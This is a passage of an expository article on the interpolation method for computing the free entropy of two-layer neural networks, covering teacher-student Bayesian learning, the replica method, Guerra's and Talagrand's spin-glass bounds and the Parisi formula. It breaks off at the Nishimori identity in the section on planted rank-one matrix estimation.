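# The interpolation method for the free entropy of two-layer neural networks

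## What is the free entropy of a neural network, and why is it hard to compute?

The free entropy of a neural network is the logarithm of a normalising constant, averaged over random data and divided by the size of the system. A Bayesian learner starts from a probability distribution over the network's weights, the prior, and updates it on data to get the posterior. Dividing by the normalising constant makes the posterior's total probability one. The free entropy measures how much the data reveal about the weights, and it determines the lowest test error that any learning procedure can reach. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same quantity, multiplied by the temperature and with its sign changed, is the free energy of a material.

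For a network with thousands of weights, the constant is an integral over thousands of dimensions, which nobody can evaluate directly. The interpolation method finds the limiting value of the free entropy by connecting the network to a simpler model, whose free entropy reduces to a few low-dimensional integrals. A parameter t, running from 0 to 1, moves between the two models, and the method controls how the free entropy changes along the way. Francesco Guerra and Fabio Toninelli developed the method in the early 2000s for spin glasses, which are models of magnets with random interactions. Jean Barbier and Nicolas Macris later adapted it to statistical inference. By then, physicists had formulas for many neural networks, some of them decades old, but no proofs.

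### A teacher, a student and a posterior

The formulas concern data from a known source. A "teacher" network with random weights labels random inputs, and a "student" network has to learn from the labelled examples. Write $d$ for the input dimension, $n$ for the number of samples and $p$ for the number of hidden units. Each input $X_\mu$, for $\mu = 1,\dots,n$, is a vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. The teacher's first layer is a $p \times d$ matrix $W^*$ with independent random entries from a prior $P_0$, and the labels follow

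$$Y_\mu \sim P_{\rm out}\Big(\cdot \,\Big|\, \frac{W^* X_\mu}{\sqrt d}\Big).$$

The $p$ numbers $W^*X_\mu/\sqrt d$ are the hidden pre-activations, and the factor $1/\sqrt d$ keeps them of order one. The output law $P_{\rm out}$ describes how the label depends on them through the activation function, the second layer and any noise. The main example in *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) is the committee machine, in which each hidden unit outputs plus or minus one, the sign of its pre-activation, and the label is the sign of the sum of these outputs. If the second-layer weights are also unknown, they must be learned along with $W$.

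In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026), for example, the Bayesian student knows the activation, the prior, the noise variance and the second-layer weights, and lacks only the matrix $W^*$ that produced the data. This is the Bayes-optimal setting. It is a useful benchmark because no practical learner knows this much, and, as Maillard, Troiani and colleagues point out in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024), the student's accuracy limits what any method can achieve on the same task. The limit holds on average over teachers, so a learner with a bias that happens to suit a particular $W^*$ can still beat the student on that $W^*$.

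By Bayes' rule the student's posterior is

$$dP(W \mid X,Y) = \frac{1}{Z(Y,X)}\, dP_0(W)\prod_{\mu=1}^n P_{\rm out}\Big(Y_\mu \,\Big|\, \frac{W X_\mu}{\sqrt d}\Big),$$

$$Z(Y,X) = \int dP_0(W)\prod_{\mu=1}^n P_{\rm out}\Big(Y_\mu \,\Big|\, \frac{W X_\mu}{\sqrt d}\Big).$$

The normalising constant $Z$ is the partition function, and the free entropy is

$$f_d = \frac1d\, \mathbb E \ln Z(Y,X),$$

where $\mathbb E$ averages over the inputs, the teacher's weights and the labels. Some authors divide by $n$ instead of $d$, which changes the value by the factor $\alpha = n/d$. Angle brackets denote the posterior average: $\langle g(W)\rangle$ is the mean of $g$ over weights drawn from the posterior, with the data held fixed. Several independent draws from the same posterior are called replicas.

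When the labels are discrete and noiseless, each factor $P_{\rm out}$ is 1 if a candidate $W$ reproduces the label and 0 otherwise, so $Z$ is the fraction of networks, weighted by the prior, that agree with the teacher on every training example.

The smallest interesting case, which can be solved by hand, has one unit with two Gaussian weights, labels equal to the sign of the pre-activation, and two samples. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, and it is uniform on a circle. The first label always rules out half the circle, so $Z = 1/2$ after one sample. The second input cuts the remaining half into two arcs, with shares $u$ and $1-u$, where $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The teacher lies in the arc of share $u$ with probability $u$, which leaves $Z = u/2$; otherwise $Z = (1-u)/2$. Averaging gives $\mathbb E\ln Z = -\ln 2 - \tfrac12 \approx -1.193$.

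### Information and the best test error

The partition function is also a probability density. If a fresh $W$ comes from the prior and the inputs are fixed, the density of the labels is exactly the integral that defines $Z$. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, use this to write

$$\mathbb E\ln Z = \mathbb E_X\int dY\, Z(Y,X)\ln Z(Y,X) = -H(Y\mid X),$$

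so the free entropy is minus the conditional entropy of the labels, per input dimension. (Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier (2023), in *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning*, write the entropy of the whole dataset at this point. Because $Z$ leaves out the density of the inputs, the conditional entropy is the strict form.) The mutual information between weights and labels, which is the drop in uncertainty about the labels when someone reveals the weights, follows by subtraction:

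$$\frac1d I(W^*;Y\mid X) = -f_d + \frac nd\, \mathbb E\ln P_{\rm out}\Big(Y_1 \,\Big|\, \frac{W^*X_1}{\sqrt d}\Big).$$

The last term is easy to compute because it involves one sample and no posterior. It equals $-\frac{\alpha}{2}\ln(2\pi e\Delta)$ for Gaussian label noise of variance $\Delta$, and it is zero for noiseless discrete labels. In the two-weight example, the labels therefore carry 1.193 nats of information about the teacher, out of a possible $2\ln 2 \approx 1.386$.

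Adding one more sample shows why this fixes the best test performance. Let $Z_n$ be the partition function with $n$ samples. The ratio $Z_{n+1}/Z_n$ is the posterior average of $P_{\rm out}$ at the new label, in other words the probability the student gave to that label before seeing it. Hence

$$\mathbb E\ln Z_{n+1} - \mathbb E\ln Z_n = \mathbb E\ln\Big\langle P_{\rm out}\Big(Y_{n+1} \,\Big|\, \frac{W X_{n+1}}{\sqrt d}\Big)\Big\rangle,$$

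and the right-hand side is minus the student's expected logarithmic loss, which no other predictor can improve. With two weights, the first label costs $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, the price of a coin flip, and the second costs 0.5. For a large network the slope of the limiting free entropy as a function of $\alpha$ gives minus the optimal logarithmic loss, wherever that slope exists.

Squared error needs one more object, the overlap

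$$Q = \frac1d\, W^* W^{\mathsf T},$$

a $p\times p$ matrix of normalised inner products between the teacher's weight vectors and those of a posterior draw. On a new Gaussian input, the pre-activations of the teacher and of the draw are jointly Gaussian, and $Q$ is their cross-covariance. For fixed $p$ and large $d$ the other covariances settle at values the prior dictates, so $Q$ is all that remains to be known. The student's best prediction is the posterior mean of the output. Barbier and colleagues (2017) note that inserting the posterior-mean weights into the network generally gives a larger error, because the output is nonlinear in the weights.

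For a single linear unit, the optimal error on the noise-free output is $\rho - q$, where $\rho$ is the prior mean square of a weight and $q$ is the mean overlap. The calculation uses the Nishimori identity, which lets us swap the true weights and a posterior draw inside averages. By the same identity, a student who predicts from one random posterior draw makes exactly twice the optimal error on the noise-free output, as Aubin and colleagues show for general activations.

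We can compute the overlap $q$ from the free entropy by modifying the problem slightly. Suppose the student also observes the weights with noise, as $\sqrt r\, W^*$ plus standard Gaussian noise. By an identity of Guo, Shamai and Verdú, the derivative of the mutual information with respect to $r$ is half the remaining squared error on the weights. For one unit, this derivative is $\frac12(\rho - q)$ per input dimension. Computing the free entropy for small $r$ therefore gives the overlap, which in turn gives the test error.

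### Averaging a logarithm

The free entropy is hard to compute because the logarithm is taken before the average over the data. Averaging $Z$ itself is manageable, because the average can move inside the integral over weights, where each sample contributes a separate factor. The logarithm prevents this step for $\mathbb E\ln Z$. Physicists call $\ln \mathbb E Z$ the annealed average and $\mathbb E\ln Z$ the quenched average. Jensen's inequality shows only that the annealed average is at least as large as the quenched one.

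In the two-weight example, $\mathbb E Z = 1/3$, so $\ln\mathbb E Z \approx -1.099$, while the true value is $-1.193$. For 500 independent copies of the example, with a thousand weights and a thousand labels in all, the partition functions multiply and their logarithms add, so the gap grows to about 47. The mean of $Z$ then exceeds its typical value by a factor of more than $10^{20}$, because extremely rare datasets dominate the mean. Dividing by $d$ does not remove the gap, since it grows in proportion to $d$. Spin glasses behave similarly. The lecture notes *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians* work through a model in which the annealed free energy is right at high temperature and wrong at low temperature.

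Physicists use the replica method to avoid averaging the logarithm directly. It starts from the identity $\mathbb E\ln Z = \lim_{m\to 0}\frac1m\ln\mathbb E Z^m$. For a positive integer $m$, the power $Z^m$ is an integral over $m$ copies of the weights, and its average over the data is tractable. In the two-weight example $\mathbb E Z^m = 2^{1-m}/(m+2)$, and letting $m$ go to 0 gives the exact answer, $-\ln 2-\frac12$. There the formula holds for every real $m \ge 0$. For a large network the calculation gives a formula only at integers, and extending it to $m$ near 0 is a guess. The lecture notes *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* (2010) call the procedure not well defined, since many functions agree at the integers and differ in between. The method also takes the limit of infinite size before the limit $m\to0$, an exchange that *New Understanding of the Bethe Approximation and the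 Replica Method* (2013) lists among the method's unproved assumptions. The next step is to optimise over all the overlaps among the copies. This is infeasible in full, so practitioners search only among symmetric solutions, usually those in which every pair of copies has the same overlap. *Finite Size Corrections to Disordered Systems* (2015) counts this restriction as a further gap in rigour. The result is the extremum of an explicit function of a few parameters, the replica-symmetric potential. Aubin and colleagues note that the calculation gives only "an extremum", without settling which variable to maximise over and which to minimise over.

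### Gaussian integration by parts

Rigorous proofs need another way to remove the logarithm, and they rely on a one-line identity. For a standard Gaussian variable $z$ and a smooth function $g$ that does not grow too fast,

$$\mathbb E[z\,g(z)] = \mathbb E[g'(z)].$$

It follows from integration by parts, because the Gaussian density $\phi$ satisfies $\phi'(z) = -z\,\phi(z)$. For several independent Gaussian variables, the same rule applies to each one, with a partial derivative on the right-hand side.

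Suppose a single weight $w^*$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the student sees $y = s w^* + z$ for a known strength $s$. Apart from factors that do not depend on the weight, the partition function is $\cosh(sy)$, and the posterior mean is $\langle w\rangle = \tanh(sy)$. If the true weight is $+1$, then $y = s+z$ and

$$\mathbb E\big[z\ln\cosh(s^2+sz)\big] = s\,\mathbb E\big[\tanh(s^2+sz)\big] = s\,\mathbb E\big[w^*\langle w\rangle\big].$$

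The left side of the identity has a logarithm multiplied by noise, and the right side has the average overlap between the true weight and a posterior draw. Differentiating the free entropy of an interpolating model with respect to $t$ produces terms like the one on the left, with inputs, weights or noise in place of $z$. Aubin and colleagues and Camilli and colleagues (2023) both use the identity to rewrite such terms.

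### Three ways to grow a network

A limit formula depends on how $p$ and $n$ grow with $d$, and the literature covers three main cases. The examples below use $d = 1000$ and count only first-layer weights.

| Regime | Hidden units p | Samples n | Weights pd | Weights per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: p fixed, n proportional to d | 3 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| Proportional: p, d and n all proportional | 500 | 2,000 | 500,000 | 250 |
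| Quadratic: p proportional to d, n proportional to d² | 500 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1 |

Doubling $d$ leaves the last column unchanged in the narrow and quadratic regimes and doubles it in the proportional one.

The narrow regime was studied first. It includes the perceptron, which has one unit, and the committee machine with a few units. The overlap is a matrix of fixed size, so we can reasonably hope for a formula for the free entropy with only a few parameters. These networks can learn what each of the teacher's hidden units does, but they represent a limited class of functions.

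In the proportional regime, the data are too scarce to determine the weights. A label of plus or minus one carries at most $\ln 2$ nats, so the 2,000 samples in the table provide at most 1,386 nats about 500,000 weights, or less than 0.003 nats per weight. *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2023) uses the replica method to predict that, for regression with odd activations, well-tuned ridge regression, a linear method, already attains the optimal error in this regime. *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues, 2025) proves the underlying equivalence under smoothness conditions by showing that the network has the same limiting mutual information per sample as a generalised linear model, a one-layer model with a possibly nonlinear and noisy output.

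When $n$ is of order $d^2$, there are again about as many samples as weights, and wide networks can do better than linear ones. In numerical experiments by Cui and colleagues, gradient-trained networks came close to zero test error with quadratically many samples, while ridge and kernel methods did worse. $\mathbb E\ln Z$ now grows like $d^2$, so one divides it by $n$ or by the number of weights. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) measures mutual information per weight, which makes $n/d^2$ act as a signal-to-noise ratio.

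The mathematics is hardest here because the overlap matrix has on the order of $d^2$ entries, and there is no guarantee in advance that a few numbers can summarise it. Maillard and colleagues obtained a closed formula for the optimal error when the activation is quadratic, which reduces the problem to estimating a single large matrix. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) extended the predictions to broad classes of activations and to several hidden layers, using methods from statistical physics without a proof.

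## How did Guerra bound the free energy of a spin glass by interpolation?

David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick introduced the model that now carries their names in 1975, as an idealised magnet with random interactions. It has $N$ spins $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. Every pair of spins interacts through its own coupling $g_{ij}$, an independent standard Gaussian number, and the energy of a configuration is

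$$H_N(\sigma) = -\sum_{i<j} \frac{g_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j}{\sqrt N} .$$

At inverse temperature $\beta$, a configuration has probability $e^{-\beta H_N(\sigma)}/Z$, where the partition function $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-\beta H_N(\sigma)}$ over all $2^N$ configurations. A positive coupling favours equal spins and a negative one favours opposite spins. These preferences conflict when the three couplings among three spins have a negative product, because no choice of the spins then satisfies all three. On average, half of all triples have a negative product.

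The spins correspond to the weights of a network and the couplings to its data, so the free entropy is $f_N = \frac1N\mathbb E\ln Z$. Because the free energy has the opposite sign, an upper bound on one is a lower bound on the other. Unlike a student network, this model has no hidden true configuration, because the couplings are pure noise. The overlap compares two replicas $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ instead:

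$$R = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i\sigma'_i .$$

As Chatterjee (2026) explains in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*, the overlap $R$ matters because it completely determines the statistical relation between the energies of two configurations. The energies are jointly Gaussian, and the covariance of any two of them is $\frac N2(R^2-\frac1N)$.

### One large system against two smaller ones

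Physicists had a formula for the limit of $f_N$ by 1980, but for two decades nobody could prove that the limit existed at low temperature. Guerra and Toninelli, in *The Thermodynamic Limit in Mean Field Spin Glass Models*, settled this in 2002 with a proof of about two pages. They split the $N$ spins into blocks of $N_1$ and $N_2$ spins, give each block fresh couplings of its own, and define

$$Z(t)=\sum_\sigma \exp\Big(-\beta\sqrt t\,H_N(\sigma)-\beta\sqrt{1-t}\,\big[H'_{N_1}(\sigma)+H''_{N_2}(\sigma)\big]\Big).$$

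At $t=1$ this is the original model, and at $t=0$ it is a product of two smaller, independent ones. (Work on neural networks often runs $t$ in the opposite direction, with the original model at $t=0$.) Differentiating in $t$ and integrating by parts over the Gaussian couplings gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac1N\mathbb E\ln Z(t)=\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\mathbb E\Big\langle \frac{N_1}{N}R_1^2+\frac{N_2}{N}R_2^2-R^2\Big\rangle ,$$

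where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the overlaps within the blocks, and the angle brackets average over two replicas of the model at $t$. Since $R$ is the weighted average of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and squaring is convex, the right-hand side is never negative. Hence

$$N f_N \;\ge\; N_1 f_{N_1}+N_2 f_{N_2}.$$

A sequence with this property converges to its supremum, by Fekete's lemma. The supremum is finite because Jensen's inequality gives $f_N\le \ln 2+\beta^2/4$. The smallest case can be checked directly. A single spin has no coupling, so $f_1=\ln 2$, and two spins have the larger value $f_2=\ln 2+\frac12\mathbb E\ln\cosh(\beta g/\sqrt2)$.

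Guerra and Toninelli also show that the probability that $\frac{1}{\beta N}\ln Z$ differs from its mean by more than $u$ is at most of order $e^{-Nu^2/2}$, so a single large sample is very likely to have nearly the limiting value. Since the limit is a supremum, every $f_N$ is a lower bound on it. But the argument does not identify the limit, and it gives no upper bound better than Jensen's. A better upper bound requires comparing the couplings with something solvable.

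### From couplings to independent fields

Each spin feels the others through the sum $\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_j g_{ij}\sigma_j$, which has many small random terms. In the replica-symmetric picture, which Montanari and Sen (2022), in *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists*, describe, these sums act like independent Gaussian fields with a common variance $q$. Guerra's path turns that picture into a comparison. Take independent standard Gaussian numbers $z_1,\dots,z_N$, fix some $q$ between 0 and 1, and let

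$$Z_t=\sum_\sigma\exp\Big(\beta\sqrt{\frac tN}\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j+\beta\sqrt{(1-t)\,q}\,\sum_i z_i\sigma_i\Big),\qquad \varphi(t)=\frac1N\mathbb E\ln Z_t .$$

The original model is again at $t=1$, so $\varphi(1)=f_N$. At $t=0$ the spins no longer interact. The sum over configurations factorises, which leaves a one-dimensional integral over a standard Gaussian $z$:

$$\varphi(0)=\ln2+\mathbb E\ln\cosh(\beta\sqrt q\,z).$$

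The square roots make the variances of the two random terms change linearly in $t$. Differentiation gives

$$\varphi'(t)=\frac{\beta}{2N}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{tN}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb E\big[g_{ij}\langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle\big]-\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-t}}\,\sum_i\mathbb E\big[z_i\langle\sigma_i\rangle\big]\Big).$$

Integration by parts now replaces each Gaussian factor by a derivative. The derivative of $\langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle$ with respect to $g_{ij}$ is $\beta\sqrt{t/N}$ times the variance of $\sigma_i\sigma_j$, and since $(\sigma_i\sigma_j)^2=1$, that variance is $1-\langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle^2$. The fields behave in the same way, so

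$$\mathbb E\big[g_{ij}\langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle\big]=\beta\sqrt{\frac tN}\;\mathbb E\big[1-\langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle^2\big],\qquad \mathbb E\big[z_i\langle\sigma_i\rangle\big]=\beta\sqrt{(1-t)q}\;\mathbb E\big[1-\langle\sigma_i\rangle^2\big].$$

The factors $\sqrt t$ and $\sqrt{1-t}$ cancel. A squared average is an average over two replicas, for example $\langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle^2=\langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\sigma'_i\sigma'_j\rangle$, and summing this over all $i$ and $j$ gives $N^2\langle R^2\rangle$. The couplings therefore contribute $\frac{\beta^2}{4}(1-\mathbb E\langle R^2\rangle)$ to the derivative, and the fields contribute $-\frac{\beta^2q}{2}(1-\mathbb E\langle R\rangle)$. Adding these and completing the square gives

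$$\varphi'(t)=\frac{\beta^2}{4}\Big[(1-q)^2-\mathbb E\big\langle(R-q)^2\big\rangle_t\Big],$$

with the subscript as a reminder that the average depends on $t$.

The formula is exact at every $N$. Extending the sum from pairs $i<j$ to all $i$ and $j$ adds only diagonal terms, which vanish because $\sigma_i^2=1$. In models where more than two spins interact at once, this step adds a correction of order $1/N$.

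Integrating from 0 to 1 yields

$$f_N=\underbrace{\ln2+\mathbb E\ln\cosh(\beta\sqrt q\,z)+\frac{\beta^2}{4}(1-q)^2}_{\textstyle \mathrm{RS}(q)}\;-\;\frac{\beta^2}{4}\int_0^1\mathbb E\big\langle(R-q)^2\big\rangle_t\,dt .$$

Guerra (2006), in *The replica symmetric region in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick mean field spin glass model*, calls an identity of this kind a sum rule. $\mathrm{RS}(q)$ is exactly the replica-symmetric potential that Sherrington and Kirkpatrick had obtained with the replica method. (Readers who consult the originals should know of some misprints. Montanari and Sen drop the minus sign of the field contribution and the integral over $t$ in the remainder, and Guerra's 2006 paper has $\frac12$ in place of $\frac14$ before $(1-q)^2$. Setting $q=0$, which must reproduce Jensen's bound, confirms the $\frac14$.)

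### A bound in one direction

The remainder is an integral of a square, so dropping it can only increase the right-hand side. This proves $f_N\le\mathrm{RS}(q)$ for every $q$ between 0 and 1 and every system size, with no assumption about how $R$ behaves. The best bound comes from the $q$ that minimises $\mathrm{RS}$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q=\mathbb E\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z).$$

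The replica calculation produces the same equation. Starr (2006), in *Parisi's Ansatz 2 and Guerra's Bounds*, points out that Guerra's theorem is the easiest way to see that the extremum in that calculation is a minimum. At $q=0$ the bound is $\ln2+\beta^2/4$, the annealed value. No other $q$ gives a smaller value when $\beta\le1$, but some positive $q$ does when $\beta>1$.

A bound in the opposite direction would need an upper limit on $\mathbb E\langle(R-q)^2\rangle_t$, and the sign of a square gives no help with that. The replica-symmetric formula is exact only if $R$ concentrates around one and the same $q$ at almost every $t$. (Barbier and Macris's adaptive path relaxes this requirement by letting $q$ vary with $t$.)

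High temperature is the case where everything works. With $q=0$ the extra fields disappear, and the model at $t$ is simply the original one at inverse temperature $\beta\sqrt t$. Guerra's 2006 calculation gives $N\,\mathbb E\langle R^2\rangle_t\to 1/(1-t\beta^2)$ as long as $t\beta^2<1$. Putting this into the sum rule for $\beta<1$ gives

$$N\Big(\ln2+\frac{\beta^2}{4}-f_N\Big)\;\to\;-\frac14\ln(1-\beta^2).$$

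At $\beta=\frac12$ the right-hand side is about 0.07. This is the total error for the whole system and does not depend on the number of spins, so the error per spin vanishes as the system grows. The total error diverges as $\beta$ approaches 1. For $\beta>1$, the overlaps do not converge to zero on the part of the path with $t>1/\beta^2$, and the annealed formula fails.

An external magnetic field $h$ adds the constant $\beta h$ to the argument of the hyperbolic functions and leaves the proof unchanged. The formula should then hold wherever $\beta^2\,\mathbb E\cosh^{-4}(\beta\sqrt q\,z+\beta h)\le1$, a region whose boundary physicists call the de Almeida–Thouless line. Toninelli proved that replica symmetry fails beyond this line. The proof that the formula holds all the way up to it took much longer. Guerra offered an argument in 2006, but *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model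 with external field* (Lopatto, 2026) credits the full result to recent work.

### The lowest energy exposes the gap

At low temperature the bound remains true but is no longer equal to the limit, and the ground state shows this clearly. Let $e_N$ be the expected maximum of $-H_N/N$, so that the lowest energy per spin is $-e_N$ on average. The partition function is at least as large as its largest term, so

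$$e_N\;\le\;\frac{f_N}{\beta}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{RS}(q)}{\beta}$$

for every $\beta$ and $q$. As $\beta\to\infty$, the minimum of $\mathrm{RS}(q)/\beta$ over $q$ tends to $\mathbb E|z|=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.798$. This is the replica-symmetric prediction: a ground-state energy of about $-0.798$ per spin.

The same inequality at a finite temperature rules out a lowest energy of $-0.798$. At $\beta=4$ and $q=0.78$, $\mathrm{RS}(q)$ is about 3.103, and dividing by 4 gives $e_N\le0.776$, so the lowest energy is at least $-0.776$ for every $N$. The formula fails because $f_N/\beta$ can only decrease as $\beta$ grows, but the minimum of $\mathrm{RS}(q)/\beta$ rises from about 0.776 at $\beta=4$ to 0.798 at zero temperature. In thermodynamic terms, the formula gives a negative entropy, which is impossible when the entropy is an average over a finite list of configurations. According to *The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick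 model* (2012), Sherrington and Kirkpatrick themselves observed "unphysical behavior" in their solution at low temperature.

### Guerra's bound for the Parisi formula

From 1979 onwards, Giorgio Parisi addressed this problem by letting the overlap take many values instead of one. His formula has a function as its parameter, and it agreed very well with simulations. In *Broken Replica Symmetry Bounds in the Mean Field Spin Glass Model* (2003), Guerra proved that Parisi's formula also bounds the free entropy from above.

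The new ingredient is an average between quenched and annealed. It uses the quantity $\frac1m\ln\mathbb E Z^m$ from the replica method, but $m$ can take any value from 0 (quenched) to 1 (annealed), and Guerra does not extrapolate from integer $m$. He gives each spin several independent fields instead of one and averages over them in turn, each with its own $m$. He chooses levels $0=q_0\le q_1\le\dots\le q_K=1$ and exponents $0\le m_1\le\dots\le m_K\le1$, and gives the field at level $a$ variance $q_a-q_{a-1}$. Starting from the last level, he replaces the partition function $Z_a$ by $Z_{a-1}=(\mathbb E_aZ_a^{m_a})^{1/m_a}$, where $\mathbb E_a$ averages only over the fields at level $a$. After all levels, he takes the logarithm and averages over the couplings.

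At $t=1$ the fields are absent and the nested averages have no effect, so the result is $f_N$. At $t=0$ the spins separate, and the same recursion acts on a single spin. To write the outcome compactly, let $x(s)=m_a$ for $s$ between $q_{a-1}$ and $q_a$, and let $\Phi(s,y)$ solve

$$\partial_s\Phi+\tfrac12\big(\partial_y^2\Phi+x(s)\,(\partial_y\Phi)^2\big)=0,\qquad \Phi(1,y)=\ln\cosh(\beta y).$$

Without an external field, Guerra's bound is

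$$f_N\;\le\;\mathcal P(x)=\ln2+\Phi(0,0)-\frac{\beta^2}{2}\int_0^1 s\,x(s)\,ds .$$

The bound holds for every $N$ and every nondecreasing function $x$ from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$, since step functions approximate the rest. Parisi's predicted limit is the infimum of $\mathcal P(x)$ over all such functions. If $x$ jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point $q$, then $\mathcal P(x)$ equals $\mathrm{RS}(q)$. The fields above the jump have $m=1$, so their average can be computed explicitly and contributes $\frac{\beta^2}{2}(1-q)$. Subtracting the integral term, which is $\frac{\beta^2}{4}(1-q^2)$, leaves the $\frac{\beta^2}{4}(1-q)^2$ in $\mathrm{RS}(q)$.

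The proof again ends in a sum rule:

$$\mathcal P(x)-f_N=\frac{\beta^2}{4}\int_0^1\sum_{a=0}^{K}w_a\,\big\langle(R-q_a)^2\big\rangle_{a,t}\,dt ,\qquad w_a=m_{a+1}-m_a ,$$

with $m_0=0$ and $m_{K+1}=1$. Every weight $w_a$ is nonnegative because the exponents increase, so the right-hand side is too. Each average $\langle\cdot\rangle_{a,t}$ reweights the fields differently and, as Guerra puts it, tends to concentrate the overlap near its own $q_a$. A broad distribution of overlaps therefore no longer forces a large remainder, as it does when a single $q$ has to serve for every pair of replicas.

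For more general interactions, the covariance of two energies is $N\xi(R)$ for some function $\xi$, and the square $\frac12(R-q)^2$ becomes $\xi(R)-\xi(q)-\xi'(q)(R-q)$, which is nonnegative when $\xi$ is convex. Interactions among three spins give a cubic $\xi$, which is not convex at negative overlaps. Talagrand (*On Guerra's broken replica-symmetry bound*, 2003) showed that the bound still holds in the limit if $\xi$ is convex on the positive axis, so it covers interactions among any fixed number of spins.

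The improvement at zero temperature is considerable. *A CLuP algorithm to practically achieve $\sim 0.76$ SK--model ground state free energy* (2025) gives 0.7979 for the replica-symmetric value and about 0.7636 for Parisi's scheme with two steps of breaking. Further steps change only the fourth decimal, so Parisi's ground-state energy is about $-0.763$ per spin. In the numerical searches of *From Maximum Cut to Maximum Independent Set* (2024), the best algorithm found configurations with an average energy of about $-0.758$ over 20 samples at each size. No configuration has an energy below the ground state, and by superadditivity the limiting $e_N$ is at least as large as $e_N$ at any finite size. Together with the two-step value, this puts the limiting ground-state energy between $-0.764$ and $-0.758$, apart from sampling error.

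### Talagrand's matching bound

Guerra stated the equality $\lim f_N=\inf_x\mathcal P(x)$ in his paper as an "expected" theorem and thought a complete proof was well out of reach. Michel Talagrand announced a proof the same year and published it in full in 2006.

The last step was to show that the remainder in the sum rule vanishes for the best $x$. Guerra's 2006 paper describes Talagrand's approach, which applies the broken-symmetry bounds to two coupled replicas. Suppose the two replicas must have an overlap close to some value $r$. If an upper bound on the free entropy of this constrained pair is strictly below the unconstrained value, then pairs with overlap close to $r$ are exponentially rare. Ruling out all the unwanted values in this way controls the remainder, so an upper bound on the enlarged system gives a lower bound on the original one. According to Chatterjee, the hard part is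 showing that confining the overlaps to the prescribed values does not lower the free entropy at leading order. Dmitry Panchenko later extended the Parisi formula to mixtures of interactions of all orders, including odd ones.

Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proves that without an external field, at every low temperature ($\beta>1$), the optimal $x$ increases throughout an interval $[0,q_\beta]$ and then jumps to 1. Since the minimiser is unique, any $x$ with finitely many steps gives a bound strictly larger than the limit.

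Finite systems also approach the limit more slowly in this phase. Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Quantitative Parisi formulas and fluctuations in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, prove that for fixed $\beta>1$ the difference between Parisi's value and $f_N$ lies between constant multiples of $N^{-11/12}$ and $N^{-2/3}$, whereas in the high-temperature phase it is of order $1/N$. Their proof uses Guerra's interpolation at finite $N$ and re-optimises the function $x$ at each $t$.

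## How does a planted signal turn a one-sided bound into an exact limit?

Planted models are easier to analyze than spin glasses. In the Bayes-optimal setting, Bayes' rule implies that, given the data, the hidden signal has the same distribution as a sample from the posterior. This reverses the sign of Guerra's remainder and makes the overlap concentrate at every signal strength. Rank-one matrix estimation, a close relative of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, is the simplest model that shows the whole argument.

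### A hidden vector in a noisy matrix

A teacher draws a vector $x^*$ with $N$ independent entries from a prior $P_0$. For every pair $i<j$ the student observes

$$Y_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{N}}\;x^*_i x^*_j+Z_{ij},$$

where the $Z_{ij}$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers and $\lambda$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. In matrix form this is $Y=\sqrt{\lambda/N}\,x^*x^{*\mathsf T}+Z$, a matrix of rank one buried in noise. Each entry on its own is almost worthless, since its signal is of order $1/\sqrt N$, but every component of $x^*$ appears in $N-1$ entries. Miolane (2018), in *Phase transitions in spiked matrix estimation*, lists problems that fit the model with a suitable prior, among them principal component analysis of sparse vectors and finding two communities in a dense random network.

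Write $\rho$ for the mean square of an entry, and assume that all entries lie in a bounded interval $[-M,M]$. The posterior is

$$dP(x\mid Y)=\frac1Z\,dP_0(x)\,\exp\sum_{i<j}\Big(\sqrt{\frac\lambda N}\,Y_{ij}x_ix_j-\frac{\lambda}{2N}x_i^2x_j^2\Big).$$

This $Z$ omits a factor that depends only on $Y$, so it is the likelihood ratio between planted data and pure noise. The free entropy $f_N=\frac1N\mathbb E\ln Z$ is therefore a relative entropy per component and cannot be negative. The mutual information per component is $\frac{\lambda\rho^2}{4}-f_N$, up to a term of order $1/N$.

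When the entries are $+1$ or $-1$, the second term in the exponent is constant, which leaves the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model at inverse temperature $\beta=\sqrt\lambda$, with the data $Y_{ij}$ in place of the random couplings. The only difference is that these couplings are weakly biased towards $x^*$.

### The Nishimori identity

The overlap between a posterior draw $x$ and the truth is $Q=\frac1N\sum_i x_ix^*_i$. Let $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(k)}$ be replicas. The Nishimori identity, named after the physicist Hidetoshi Nishimori, is

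$$\mathbb E\big\langle g(Y,x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(k)})\big\rangle=\mathbb E\big\langle g(Y,x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(k-1)},x^*)\big\rangle$$

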